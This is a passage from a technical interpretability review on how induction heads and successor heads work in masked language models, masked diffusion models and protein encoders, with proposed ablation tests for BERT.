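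At masking rate $t$, a text of $n$ tokens has about $tn$ masks, so dividing by $t$ gives every rate the same total weight. Each masked token therefore counts for more when few are masked. BERT's objective is roughly the part of this integral at $t = 0.15$. Catruna and Radoi used a cosine schedule, which spreads training unevenly across the rates, but the model's task at each rate is the same as BERT's.

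### Induction scores

The induction score, like $G$ in the BERT protocol above, measures how much the correct token's log-probability rises when the sequence contains a repeat, compared with an unrepeated sequence. A gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

| Model | Test | Score (nats) | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, one layer | Repeated sequence | Near 0 | About 1 |
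| Masked, two layers | Source on the left | 4.13 | 62 |
| Masked, two layers | Source on the right | 4.07 | 59 |
| Decoder | Left context | 3.46 | 32 |
| Masked | Left context only | 2.23 | 9 |
| Masked | Context on both sides | 4.39 | 81 |

The one-layer result is as expected, since a first-layer head cannot match neighbours. With a second layer, the model can use a repeat almost equally well in either direction. The difference between 4.13 and 4.07 nats is about 6% in probability. A model that had learned only the decoder's circuit would have scored much lower in reverse.

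The last three rows vary the context around the mask, which is separate from the direction of the source. In "red fox ran home and red fox MASK home", the source is on the left, but the mask has useful neighbours on both sides. With everything to the right of the mask hidden, the masked model has the same information as a decoder but does 1.23 nats worse. With both sides visible, it does 0.93 nats better than the decoder. Catruna and Radoi conclude that the masked model's advantage comes from seeing both sides, and that its one-sided mechanism is no stronger than the decoder's.

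Several things could explain the masked model's weakness with left context alone. Its next-token head has no useful token to attend to, and the model has probably seen few inputs like this in training, since random masking rarely hides every token after a certain point. The decoder's matching task is also easier, because its query does not depend on an earlier head.

The two-sided score of 4.39 nats is close to twice the left-only score of 2.23, as we would expect if the left and right neighbours supported separate heads that each raised the correct token's logit. Measuring the score with only the right context visible would test this directly. If that score were also about 2.2 nats, the two sides would be contributing almost independently.

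A model can score high without usually filling the mask correctly. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the model gives each one an equal chance without the repeat, a gain of 4.13 nats would raise the correct token's probability from 0.002% to about 0.12%. The average could also come from a mixture of confident successes and complete failures. The scores are good evidence that the models use the repeat, but top-1 accuracy would also help anyone comparing them with BERT.

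### The heads in the circuit

The circuit contains one previous-token head and one next-token head in the first layer, followed by four or five induction heads. That is six or seven of the 32 heads in a two-layer model. Catruna and Radoi tested these roles by replacing heads' outputs with their averages. Doing this to either the previous-token or the next-token heads caused a large drop in the induction score, so the models have no complete backup for them.

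BERT may be harder to damage by removing a single head, because the 12-layer model has several previous-token and next-token heads, and more than one of them could supply the same later head. If removing one had little effect, the circuit that Catruna and Radoi found could still be present. The experimenter would need to remove all the previous-token heads below the candidate induction head, then all the next-token heads, and then both groups together.

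In the neighbour experiment described earlier, a second pair of matching neighbours added nearly as much to the score as the first.

This is more than a pure previous-token head and a pure next-token head could achieve in a two-layer model. The token two places to the left of the mask can affect the second layer's query only if a first-layer head reads that token directly. Either the neighbour heads put some of their attention two places away, or other first-layer heads contribute. Two induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' decoder draw on tokens further back in a similar way. In BERT, one previous-token head can read the output of another, which moves information two places in two steps, so a late induction head could match a much wider context.

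Conflicting contexts provide another test of the circuit. Suppose a text contains "red fox ran away" and "dogs sat home today", followed by "fox MASK home". The mask's left neighbour, "fox", appeared earlier before "ran", while its right neighbour, "home", appeared after "sat". Removing the previous-token head should therefore move the model's prediction towards "sat", and removing the next-token head should move it towards "ran". General damage to the model would lower both predictions without favouring either. Conflict prompts are therefore a useful check in BERT, where removing a short-range head can harm almost any task.

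### How the induction heads find the source

Catruna and Radoi used the weights to show how the induction heads use the neighbour heads' output.

With no MLPs, the vector that enters the second layer is the sum of the token embedding, the position embedding and each first-layer head's output. As in the earlier "red fox" expansion, the attention score from mask $m$ to source $s$ therefore splits into one term for every pair of components:

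$$\text{score}(m, s) = \sum_a \sum_b \frac{(W_Q\, a_m)^\top (W_K\, b_s)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $a_m$ is a component of the vector at the mask, $b_s$ is a component of the vector at the source, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The grid below uses invented numbers for a head that matches left neighbours. It leaves out the other first-layer heads.

| Component at the mask | Source: own token | Source: position | Source: previous-token head | Source: next-token head |
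|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask embedding | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Position | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Previous-token head | 0.3 | 0.1 | **5.0** | 0.2 |
| Next-token head | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The terms add up to 7.7, of which 5.0 comes from the match between the previous-token head's outputs at two positions. In "red fox ran home and red fox MASK home", the head copies "fox" to both the mask and the position of "ran", and these two copies match.

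Removing the previous-token head's output from the query deletes the third row and leaves a score of 2.1. Removing it from the key deletes the third column and leaves 2.0. The match disappears either way, so the circuit needs both Q-composition and K-composition.

The real models have the same structure. For every induction head that Catruna and Radoi selected in the six models, the largest term was the one in which the same neighbour head supplied both the query and the key. This term was between 2.7 and 8.3, and every other term was below 2.4. Some induction heads match through the previous-token head and others through the next-token head, although a single head could in principle do both.

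The range from 2.7 to 8.3 covers a large difference in strength, because the softmax turns scores into weights exponentially. In a text of 400 tokens where the source scores higher than every other position by exactly this term, an advantage of 2.7 would give the source about 4% of the head's attention, and 8.3 would give it 91%. A head at the bottom of the range would need the smaller terms as well to focus on one token. Even 4% is about 14 times the uniform level, though, and the outputs of several such heads add together.

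These models have position embeddings in the residual stream, as BERT does, so a head could have relied on a fixed distance between the copies. That would have produced a large term between the two position embeddings. No such term exceeded 2.4, which suggests that distance plays at most a secondary role. In another position-based circuit, a duplicate-token head copies a position number. This takes three attention steps in an encoder, so the two-layer models cannot implement it, but BERT could because it has 12 layers.

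### What the heads copy

Catruna and Radoi then examined the OV circuit. For one representative induction head, they computed how attending to each of 26 randomly chosen tokens changes the logits of all 26. Attending to a token tended to raise that token's own logit the most. Chen and Yeh's search of BERT did not measure this copying.

Over the full vocabulary, the attended token got the highest logit for about one source token in five. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a random map would put the right token first only about once in 50,000 times.

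The head's size probably explains part of this. The models have a width of 512 and 16 heads, so each head has 32 dimensions if the heads split the width equally, as is usual. Thirty-two dimensions are too few to give every token in a large vocabulary a clearly separate direction, so similar tokens will often get similar outputs. A head can still be useful if it puts the right token near the top, because the other induction heads may give high scores to different wrong tokens. The heads in the 12-layer BERT have 64 dimensions, so they could copy somewhat more precisely, but their output also has to pass through the later layers.

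A test of copying in BERT should therefore report the average rank of the attended token as well as the share of tokens ranked first, because the average rank would distinguish a head that copies imprecisely from one that does not copy. Adding up the outputs of all the candidate heads before ranking the tokens would also help, since the sum is closer to what the model uses.

### Does the masking rate matter?

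The circuit depends much more on whether the tokens near the mask are visible than on how many are hidden elsewhere. When Catruna and Radoi kept the two nearest tokens on each side visible, the two-layer models' score rose from 4.31 to 4.71 nats as the overall masking rate increased to 90%. The score may have risen because fewer visible tokens were competing for attention. When they masked the nearby tokens instead, the score fell to about 0.5. The three-layer models behaved the same way.

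The models encode the masking rate, which is the share of tokens that are masked. Catruna and Radoi trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from a model's internal vectors, to estimate this rate from the vector at a single position. The probe failed on the input embeddings because one token contains no information about the rest of the text. After the first attention layer, it explained 82% to 91% of the variation in the masking rate. A head could compute the rate by attending equally to every position, since the mask embedding's share of the average would then equal the share of masked tokens.

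This information affects predictions. Adding distant masks while keeping the nearby tokens fixed raised the entropy at the masked position by 0.29 to 0.45 nats, so the model spread its probability over more tokens. Catruna and Radoi then took the part of the first-layer vector that encodes the masking rate from a run on heavily masked text and inserted it into a run on lightly masked text. This reproduced about 40% of the entropy increase on average, ranging from 13% to 88% across the six models. An equally large change in a random direction had little effect.

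A model can have a high induction score under heavy masking and still make less confident predictions, because the score is the difference between the correct token's log-probability in repeated and unrepeated text. If extra masks lower both log-probabilities by the same amount, the score stays the same. This may partly reconcile the high score with *Masks Can Be Distracting*, which found that adding mask tokens can substantially impair the use of context in masked diffusion models, and that these models do much better when the relevant information is close to the prediction. Experiments on BERT should therefore keep the number of masks constant across conditions and report the log-probabilities as well as their difference.

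### How far the result carries over to BERT

The difference in masking rate is probably the least serious obstacle. A model needs visible neighbours to learn to match them, and BERT's training provides them more often than diffusion training does. About 12% of tokens are masks in BERT's training, so the two nearest tokens on each side of a given mask are all unmasked about 60% of the time. This falls to 6% at a masking rate of 50%, and the average over an even spread of rates is 20%.

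BERT has less practice with heavily masked text. In *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, Amador Díaz López (2026) had the 12-layer BERT fill in masks step by step without further training. It restored 61.0% of the hidden tokens at 15% masking, 37.5% at 45% and 24.4% at 60%. Any model would get worse with less context, so the decline can't be attributed to unfamiliar masking rates alone. But a BERT head that stopped working at 60% masking might still be an induction head under the conditions BERT was trained for, so the first tests should stay close to 15%.

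Catruna and Radoi's models also differ from BERT in always replacing a hidden token with the mask token. BERT sometimes substitutes a random token or leaves the original in place, so its heads have to work when neighbouring tokens are occasionally wrong and when the position being predicted contains an ordinary token. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) found that using only the mask token gave better results after fine-tuning on every task it compared except one. It did not examine attention heads, so the rule's effect on induction is unknown. Training small models with each rule would test this with little compute.

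The missing MLPs are a bigger concern. BERT has an MLP after every attention layer, with a hidden layer four times as wide as the residual stream (Devlin et al.). An MLP can combine "fox" and "home" into a feature that stands for the pair, and a later head could match that feature directly. The induction head would behave the same way on repeated text, but the neighbour heads' terms in the QK decomposition could be small. Small terms would therefore be weak evidence against induction in BERT.

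Large masked diffusion models seem to use MLPs in this way for some tasks. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced how LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B recall facts. Attention in the lowest layers gathers information at the words that name the subject, and early MLPs then use it to look up the fact. In Dream-7B, attention at the subject had a large effect in layers 0 to 5 and almost none from layer 6 onwards. Recalling a fact differs from copying a repeated token, but the result shows that early attention can prepare information for MLPs as well as for later heads. MLPs do not necessarily prevent induction heads from forming. Pomerants and colleagues found induction heads in large protein encoders whose repeat circuit includes most of the MLPs.

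LayerNorm also makes BERT's scores harder to decompose, because its rescaling makes one head's contribution depend on the other heads' outputs. Catruna and Radoi analysed versions of their models without LayerNorm, so that the components at each position add up exactly. In BERT, an experimenter can decompose the score approximately by holding the scaling factors fixed at their values for a particular input, and should then confirm any large term by ablation.

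BERT also adds a segment embedding to each token, because Devlin and colleagues trained it to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first. If a test puts one copy in each segment, a head could use this embedding to attend to the other copy. Putting the whole input in one segment removes this clue.

Finally, Catruna and Radoi used repeated random tokens, so their results do not show how often the circuit contributes to predictions in ordinary text.

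A series of small models could connect these results to BERT. An experimenter could start with the two-layer masked model, fix the masking rate at 15%, then add BERT's replacement rule, LayerNorm and MLPs one at a time, repeating the ablations after each change. If the circuit remained after all four changes, its absence from BERT would be surprising. If it disappeared after one of them, that would show where to look for a different mechanism.

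### Larger masked diffusion models

Two studies from January 2026 examined much larger models, but neither tested for this circuit. *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaDA and Dream put less of their attention on a single default token than the decoders Llama and Qwen do. The tokens that attract the most attention also change between layers and as the model fills in masks, so an induction score from one step of generation may not hold at another. Heads that attend to relevant passages while the model produces an answer were mostly in the middle and later layers. These could include induction heads, but the measure does not test whether they choose where to attend by matching neighbouring tokens.

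*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared Dream-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B with the decoders they were made from. Of the 1,000 most important connections in each model, Dream and its original decoder shared about 320 on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other connections left it at 92.4%. On an arithmetic puzzle that requires planning ahead, the two models shared only about 16 connections, and the important ones in Dream were much closer to the input. Training a decoder to fill masks can therefore preserve some circuits and replace others. An induction head in Dream might be left over from the original decoder, whereas Catruna and Radoi's masked models had to learn theirs from scratch.

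## Confirming the circuit in pretrained protein encoders

Catruna and Radoi could trace the induction circuit exactly because their models were small and had no MLPs. Protein encoders are a harder test because they have MLPs, LayerNorm and dozens of layers, and were trained for biology. Pomerants and colleagues found the same basic sequence in two of them, in which early heads attend to nearby positions and later induction heads attend to the aligned token and copy it. This is the best evidence so far of induction heads in a pretrained encoder, although the study did not test how the models perform without these heads.

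### Filling gaps in protein repeats

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids, and call each position in the chain a residue. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, because errors in copying DNA can duplicate part of a gene. The two copies then mutate separately and become less similar.

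Both models come from the company EvolutionaryScale. The open version of ESM-3 has 1.4 billion parameters and 48 layers of 24 heads, while ESM-C has 600 million parameters and 36 layers of 18 heads. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* describes ESM-C as an ordinary masked language model of protein sequences. ESM-3 also learned to fill in masked information about proteins' structure and function, but Pomerants and colleagues gave it only sequences. Hayes et al. (2025) report in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* that ESM-3 was trained on many masking patterns. In this respect, it is closer to a masked diffusion model than to BERT.

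Both models use rotary position embeddings, so the form of induction that copies position numbers is unlikely here.

Pomerants and colleagues masked one residue in one copy of a repeat and asked the model to fill it in. They used three kinds of sequence:

| Sequence | ESM-3 accuracy | ESM-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random residues containing two identical segments of 10 to 30 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
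| Natural protein with two identical segments | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Natural protein whose segments differ at up to half their positions | 79.0% | 79.7% |

In the last row, at least one residue next to the mask is misleading. Most errors came from short repeats with many differences. When 25% to 50% of positions differed, ESM-3 was right 45% of the time on repeats of up to 10 residues and 96% on repeats of 26 or more.

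Accuracy fell below 50% in both models when one copy had gained or lost residues near the mask. Beyond such a gap, residues at the same distance from the mask and from its source no longer correspond, so heads that read at fixed distances would supply mismatched information. Pomerants and colleagues left these repeats out of the circuit search.

### What predictions alone can show

In *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) had already shown that when a sequence is repeated, a protein encoder looks up masked residues in the other copy. They gave ESM2, an older model, proteins that were each followed by a second copy, and it predicted every masked residue with almost complete certainty. The same happened with random sequences.

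Masking the aligned residue in the second copy as well brought the uncertainty back, but masking a different residue there did not. In one protein, changing the aligned residue from tryptophan to lysine, a poor chemical fit, led ESM2 to predict lysine. Thousands of similar substitutions gave the same general result, so the model copies whatever is at the aligned position.

This behaviour does not prove that attention heads do the copying. Kantroo and colleagues found that CARP, a masked protein model built from convolutions instead of attention, also made nearly certain predictions when the repeated segment was shorter than about 70 residues. Finding the mechanism in ESM-3 and ESM-C therefore required examining their internal computations.

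### Searching for the circuit

The search compares the model's activity on a sequence with its activity on a counterfactual, a version in which the repeat no longer helps. Pomerants and colleagues made each counterfactual by replacing every residue in the unmasked copy with the amino acid that most readily substitutes for it in evolution, according to a standard table called BLOSUM62. In one of their examples, the hidden residue is V:

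| | Residues |
|---|---|
| Masked copy | R L R H Q L S F Y G _ P F A L G |
| Other copy | K L R H Q L S F Y G **V** A F A L G |
| Counterfactual of the other copy | R I K Y E I A Y F A **I** S Y S I A |

The copies agree at 13 visible positions in the original but only at the first, by chance, in the counterfactual, where the source has also changed from V to I. The comparison therefore detects both components that help find the source and components that copy it, without distinguishing between them.

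Activation patching would test each of ESM-3's 1,152 heads and 48 MLPs in a separate run, or 1,200 runs for every pair of sequences. Pomerants and colleagues used attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how much the log-probability $L$ of the correct residue would change if a component's output changed slightly. If $a_c(s)$ is the output of component $c$ on the original sequence and $a_c(\hat{s})$ its output on the counterfactual, the estimated effect is

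$$I_c = \big(a_c(\hat{s}) - a_c(s)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \nabla_{a_c} L_k$$

where the sum runs over five points between the two inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced this averaging. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, a gradient taken at the original input alone can miss an important component if the model's output is locally flat there. This matters for exact repeats, where the model is often so certain that a small change to one head makes almost no difference, even if a large change would.

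Attribution scores are still estimates. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the simpler, single-gradient version with real patching on one task and found that the two were only weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$) and that the single-gradient version overestimated effects by a factor of about two. Averaging the gradients should help, but a single head's score can't replace an ablation.

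Pomerants and colleagues therefore tested the resulting circuits by intervention. They ranked the components by the size of their estimated effects, kept the top ones, and replaced the outputs of all the others with their values on the counterfactual. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the repeat's benefit that survives:

$$F = \frac{L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{counterfactual}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

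Suppose the average log-probability of the correct residue is −0.1 in the full model, −3.1 on the counterfactual and −0.5 with only the circuit intact. Then $F$ is 2.6/3.0, or 0.87, which passes the 0.85 threshold that Pomerants and colleagues chose. But the typical probability of the correct residue falls from about 0.90 to 0.61, so a circuit can pass and still leave out parts of the model that noticeably affect its predictions.

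### How large the circuits are

In ESM-3, about 14% of components were enough for exact repeats and about 17% for approximate ones. ESM-C needed about 25%. These percentages understate the circuits' size because each MLP counts as one component, as each head does. The ESM-3 circuit for approximate repeats contained 158 heads on average, or 14% of the total, but 46 of the 48 MLPs. Within those MLPs, keeping about 3% of the neurons was enough for a faithfulness of around 80%.

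The circuit for approximate repeats also worked on exact repeats, but the circuits for exact repeats did not fully work on approximate ones. Handling mutations therefore seems to require components beyond a shared core.

Pomerants and colleagues also created counterfactuals by shuffling the unmasked copy, masking it, and substituting very dissimilar amino acids. Most of the components in the original circuit reappeared, although the alternative circuits were often larger. Corrupting a segment the same distance away on the other side of the masked copy harmed the predictions much less, so the models were using the repeat specifically.

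### Three groups of heads

Pomerants and colleagues repeated the search on five samples of approximate repeats and kept the heads that appeared in at least four of the five circuits. They then described each head by features such as its induction score and how consistently it attends at one distance, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the heads into three groups:

| Group | Heads in ESM-3 | Heads in ESM-C | Mean induction score, ESM-3 | Mean induction score, ESM-C |
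|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-position | 99 | 62 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Biased towards certain amino acids | 43 | 28 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| Induction | 7 | 12 | 0.650 | 0.493 |

With layers numbered from zero, ESM-3's induction heads are in layers 23 (two heads), 28, 29, 38 (two heads) and 42, and ESM-C's are spread over layers 12 to 35.

Relative-position heads occur throughout both models, so many of them cannot act as the neighbour heads in the two-layer circuit. In ESM-3, only 18 of the 99 come before layer 23 and could supply the first induction heads, while 29 come after layer 42, too late to supply any. The label "relative-position" is also loose, since the group's mean score of 0.992 corresponds to a typical variation in distance of 0.8% of the protein's length, or 1.6 residues in a protein of 200.

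Pomerants and colleagues hand-picked the features used to group the heads after looking at attention maps, so a type of head they did not notice would still have been placed in one of the three groups. For ESM-C, one of their two criteria for the number of groups supported two, but they chose three because the result was easier to interpret. Statistical tests confirmed that the groups differ on every feature, but this is weak support for the grouping because the algorithm had used those same features to separate the heads.

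Still, the induction heads' mean score is more than ten times that of either other group in both models, and their attention changes most when the counterfactual removes the repeat.

### What the induction score requires

The pattern-matching part of the induction score is the average attention between aligned positions, as defined earlier. For a sequence $s$, the copying part starts from the token $t^*$ that receives the most attention from the mask. The logit lens turns the head's output at the mask into a probability $P(t)$ for each token in the vocabulary $V$. Subtracting the average probability and setting negative results to zero gives $\tilde{P}(t) = \max(P(t) - 1/|V|,\, 0)$, and the score is

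$$\text{Copying}_h(s) = \frac{\tilde{P}(t^*)}{\sum_{t \in s} \tilde{P}(t)}$$

where the sum includes each distinct token in the sequence once. Both parts are then averaged over all sequences.

ESM-3 has 29 sequence tokens, so the average probability is 0.034. Suppose the mask attends most to a V, and the head's output gives V a probability of 0.40, I 0.10, L 0.05 and every other token less than 0.034. These three probabilities exceed the average by 0.366, 0.066 and 0.016, so the copying score is 0.366/0.448, or 0.82.

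Neither part can exceed 1. With a mean of 0.650, ESM-3's two parts add up to 1.3 on average, so each must average at least 0.3. ESM-3's induction heads, taken together, therefore both match and copy. The same can't be concluded for ESM-C's heads, because one part alone could produce their mean of 0.493.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for using the matching score alone in decoders, since nearly all heads copy to some extent. The matching score alone would not work in an encoder because of identity matching.

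### From nearby residues to the answer

To see how the groups work together, Pomerants and colleagues estimated how much each one's output affects the others and the final prediction. These are the main results for ESM-3, multiplied by 1,000:

| Source | Effect on induction heads | Effect on MLPs | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0.82 | 11.75 | 0.00 |
| Relative-position heads | 1.56 | 4.18 | 2.63 |
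| Amino-acid-biased heads | 0.85 | 1.06 | 8.52 |
| Induction heads | 1.92 | 5.38 | 40.94 |
| MLPs | 2.02 | 1.55 | 65.51 |

Induction heads and MLPs have by far the largest direct effects on the output. These effects are averages over individual helpful connections, not totals for each group. If every member of both groups had a helpful connection to the output, the 45 MLPs that consistently appear in the circuit would have about ten times the total direct effect of the seven induction heads.

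The first column is consistent with the circuit in small masked models, because relative-position heads affect induction heads more than the raw input does. But MLPs affect induction heads slightly more than relative-position heads do, and relative-position heads affect MLPs more than twice as much as they affect induction heads. Some information about nearby residues therefore probably reaches the induction heads through MLPs, as might also happen in BERT. In ESM-C, however, the input has a relatively strong direct effect on the induction heads. The central finding in the small models was that the same earlier head supplies both the query and the key of an induction head. These estimates cannot test that, because they combine the two.

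The MLPs may help the models tolerate mutations. Many of their important neurons respond to groups of amino acids that often replace each other in evolution. An induction head that reads such a neuron's output could treat two similar residues as a partial match.

The logit lens shows that, in both models, induction heads in the middle layers are the first group to promote the correct residue at the mask. MLPs promote it in later layers, although the final MLP in ESM-3 lowers the model's confidence.

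ESM-3 also has a neuron in layer 38 that responds almost exclusively to the residue aligned with the mask. The source position must therefore have received information about the mask. This usually cannot happen in a decoder, where the source comes before the position that copies from it.

### Could the heads be matching identical residues?

Identity matching can inflate the pattern-matching score, but the small alphabet limits the effect. With 20 amino acids, each appears about ten times on average in a protein of 200 residues, so a head that attended equally to every identical residue would put only about 0.1 of its attention on the aligned one. That is well below the minimum average of 0.3 for ESM-3's induction heads. However, a head that compares the visible residue together with its neighbours could still score highly, even if it couldn't find the source when that residue is masked.

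A late head might instead match a residue that the model has already predicted. This is unlikely for the two heads in layer 23, because no earlier group promotes the correct answer. It remains possible for the three heads in layers 38 and 42, which come after four other induction heads. Running the decoy test on those three would help settle the question.

Pomerants and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the neighbour control for duplicate-token heads. They started with exact repeats and gradually mutated the unmasked copy, but kept the residue aligned with the mask. The induction heads' estimated contribution stayed level or rose at first, then dropped sharply. The last column below is a calculation from their results:

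| Length of repeat | Share of residues changed when the contribution drops | Identical residues left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30–40% | 6–7 |
| 20 | About 70% | About 6 |
| 30 | 75–80% | 6–8 |

The source residue was still present each time, so the heads must depend on the residues around it. The number of identical residues left at the drop is nearly constant, even though the share of residues changed varies widely. One of these identical residues is the source, whose counterpart in the other copy is masked, so the heads seem to need roughly five or six matching residues around it.

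### Why one neighbour is a weak cue

A single matching neighbour does little to narrow down where to look in a protein. If all 20 amino acids are equally common, a sequence of 200 random residues contains about ten places where the left neighbour matches. Requiring the right neighbour to match as well leaves 0.5 accidental matches on average, and requiring a third residue leaves 0.025. In 200 random tokens from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000, requiring just one neighbour to match leaves 0.007. One BERT token is therefore about as informative as 3.4 amino acids.

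Mutations make the protein task harder because any of a residue's neighbours may fail to match. Kantroo and colleagues tested an extreme case with pairs of random sequences that agreed only at every other position. ESM2 still favoured the aligned residues, so it must have combined evidence from several non-adjacent positions.

This may be why ESM-3 has so many relative-position heads. In Catruna and Radoi's models, by contrast, matching more than two neighbours on each side added almost nothing to the induction score. A text encoder may therefore need only a few neighbour heads. Finding far fewer of them in BERT than in ESM-3 would not be evidence against induction.

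Copying is easier in proteins too. ESM-C's heads have 64 dimensions, the same as BERT's, but they have to distinguish only 20 amino acids instead of about 30,000 tokens. A BERT induction head could therefore have a much lower copying score than one in a protein encoder and still be useful.

### The missing ablation

The faithfulness test shows that the circuit as a whole is nearly sufficient, but it always left the induction heads in place, so it does not show that the models need them. Other components might be able to perform the same function.

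Experiments on decoders show what a direct test would look like. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three models while they predicted synthetic sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

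An experimenter could run the ablation protocol described for BERT on ESM-3's seven induction heads, drawing the comparison sets from the other 113 heads in the same five layers. The random sequences are the best place to start because they contain no biological clues that the model could use instead. If the induction heads are essential, accuracy should fall from 99.8% towards 5%, the accuracy of random guessing among 20 amino acids.

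Ablating the MLPs in the same layers would also be useful. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head from small decoders and found that removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. A large drop from removing ESM-3's induction heads would show that the model depends on them, but not that they matter more than the MLPs.

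## Testing for successor heads

All the evidence for successor heads comes from decoders. No one seems to have published a test for them in BERT, RoBERTa or any other masked language model, so we don't know whether encoders have them. The decoder test relies on the model's weights, so it is fairly easy to adapt to encoders.

### How the decoder test works

Gould and colleagues used eight ordered series: numerals, number words, ranks such as "first" and "second", letters, days, months, and the abbreviated forms of days and months. For each item $t$, they computed what a head $h$ would write if it put all its attention on that item:

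$$\text{logits}_h(t) = W_U\, W_{OV}^{h}\, \text{MLP}_1(W_E\, t)$$

Gould and colleagues call this the effective OV circuit. It differs from the copying table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ only in including the first MLP. This matters because a token's representation changes sharply between the embedding and the first MLP's output, as Ameisen and Batson (2024) noticed in a decoder at Anthropic (*Circuits Updates*).

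The head succeeds on an item if the next item gets the highest logit in the series. Its successor score is the share of items on which it succeeds, and the cut-off is one half. Here are invented logits for one head on three days and three months:

| Item | Next item | Highest of the others | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday, 4.1 | Wednesday, 2.9 | Yes |
| Tuesday | Wednesday, 3.8 | Thursday, 3.0 | Yes |
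| Saturday | Sunday, 3.1 | Monday, 2.6 | Yes |
| January | February, 3.5 | March, 3.3 | Yes |
| June | July, 1.9 | August, 2.4 | No |
| November | December, 1.2 | November, 2.0 | No |

The head succeeds on four of six items, so it scores 0.67 and qualifies. Random logits would give about 0.11, because there are seven days and twelve months to choose from. However, the head fails on two of its three months, which the overall score does not show.

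Real heads can be just as uneven. According to *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), head 9.1 in GPT-2 small scores 90.63% on number words, against an average of 2.97% for all heads. It doesn't seem to turn a month into the next month, but it is the only head that turns a month into the next rank, as in "February" to "third". Scores are therefore worth reporting separately for each series.

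### What the decoder experiments found

Gould and colleagues found no successor heads in GPT-2 Large, a decoder, although other GPT-2 models have them. If BERT also has none, the difference between encoders and decoders is not necessarily the reason.

Their explanation of how the heads count relies on features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that represent a property of the input. They found a set of "mod-10" features, one for each final digit. The feature for 5, for example, is active for both "5" and "15". Swapping one feature for another changes the head's output. Subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 should make the head favour "eighth" instead of "sixth". These edits failed on days and letters, so the mod-10 features explain only part of what the heads do.

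Ameisen and Batson repeated the search in an 18-layer decoder, and describe their results as preliminary. They ranked each successor against the items in every series, a stricter test than ranking it only within its own series. The best head still succeeded on about 80% of items and the second best on about 60%. After the correct answer, the best head tended to promote the equivalent items in other series. For example, "1" promoted "2" most, but also "two", "second" and "February". The head almost always suppressed earlier items in the same series.

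They also tested whether the model uses these heads by running it on whole series such as "1 2 3 4 5", replacing each head's output with its average, and measuring how much the correct logit changed. The three heads with the highest successor scores, in layers 10, 11 and 13, ranked first, third and fifth by this measure. The heads ranked second and fourth were in layers 3 and 5 and did not look like successor heads, but they may prepare information for the later ones. Attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut, agreed poorly with the other methods except on the top head. In BERT, it is practical to ablate every head instead.

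A further analysis treated every head as a mixture of a few common patterns, including succession, and looked for those patterns statistically. This method could be useful in an encoder, where several heads might each contribute weakly to succession without any passing the 50% threshold. A simpler check for this would be to add up the outputs of the best-scoring heads before ranking the items.

### The nearest test in a masked model

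The closest published experiment in a masked model uses a different numerical task. Kong and colleagues tested Dream-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B, the masked diffusion models made from decoders, on completing sentences with a year later than one already given. Dream was right 91.8% of the time and DiffuLLaMA 83.2%. Of the 1,000 most important connections for this task, Dream shared about 450 with its original decoder, but DiffuLLaMA shared about 100 with Llama 2.

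A model can do this task without a successor head, because any later year counts as correct. A head that raises the scores of all later years equally would be enough.

DiffuLLaMA would be a good first model for a successor test, because Gould and colleagues found successor heads in the Llama 2 family and the architecture is largely the same. A successor head in DiffuLLaMA could be left over from Llama 2, though, so finding one would show only that such heads can survive training on masked text. BERT and RoBERTa learned from masked text from the start, so they are better suited to testing whether this training creates successor heads.

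### Adapting the test to BERT

The first change is to the input. BERT adds together a token, a position and a segment embedding (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025), then applies LayerNorm to the sum. Leaving out the position and segment embeddings would therefore change how LayerNorm rescales the token embedding. The easiest solution is to run BERT on an input containing only the item and the special tokens, and keep the vector at the item's position after the first layer. The experimenter can set the position number by hand, average the results over about 20 positions, and keep every token in the first segment.

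BERT's placement of LayerNorm is the next difficulty. A head in the fifth layer adds its output to a vector that passes through 16 LayerNorms before the output layer, and each one rescales the head's contribution.

The output layer also needs different treatment. Its last step multiplies by the input embedding matrix and adds a bias for each token, as *Language models and Automated Essay Scoring* (2019) describes. Before that, BERT applies another learned matrix, a nonlinear function and one more LayerNorm. Because of the nonlinear function, we cannot multiply all the matrices together as in GPT-2. We can instead measure how the logits change when we add the head's output to a real vector:

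$$\Delta_h(t) = T\big(z + o_h(t)\big) - T(z)$$

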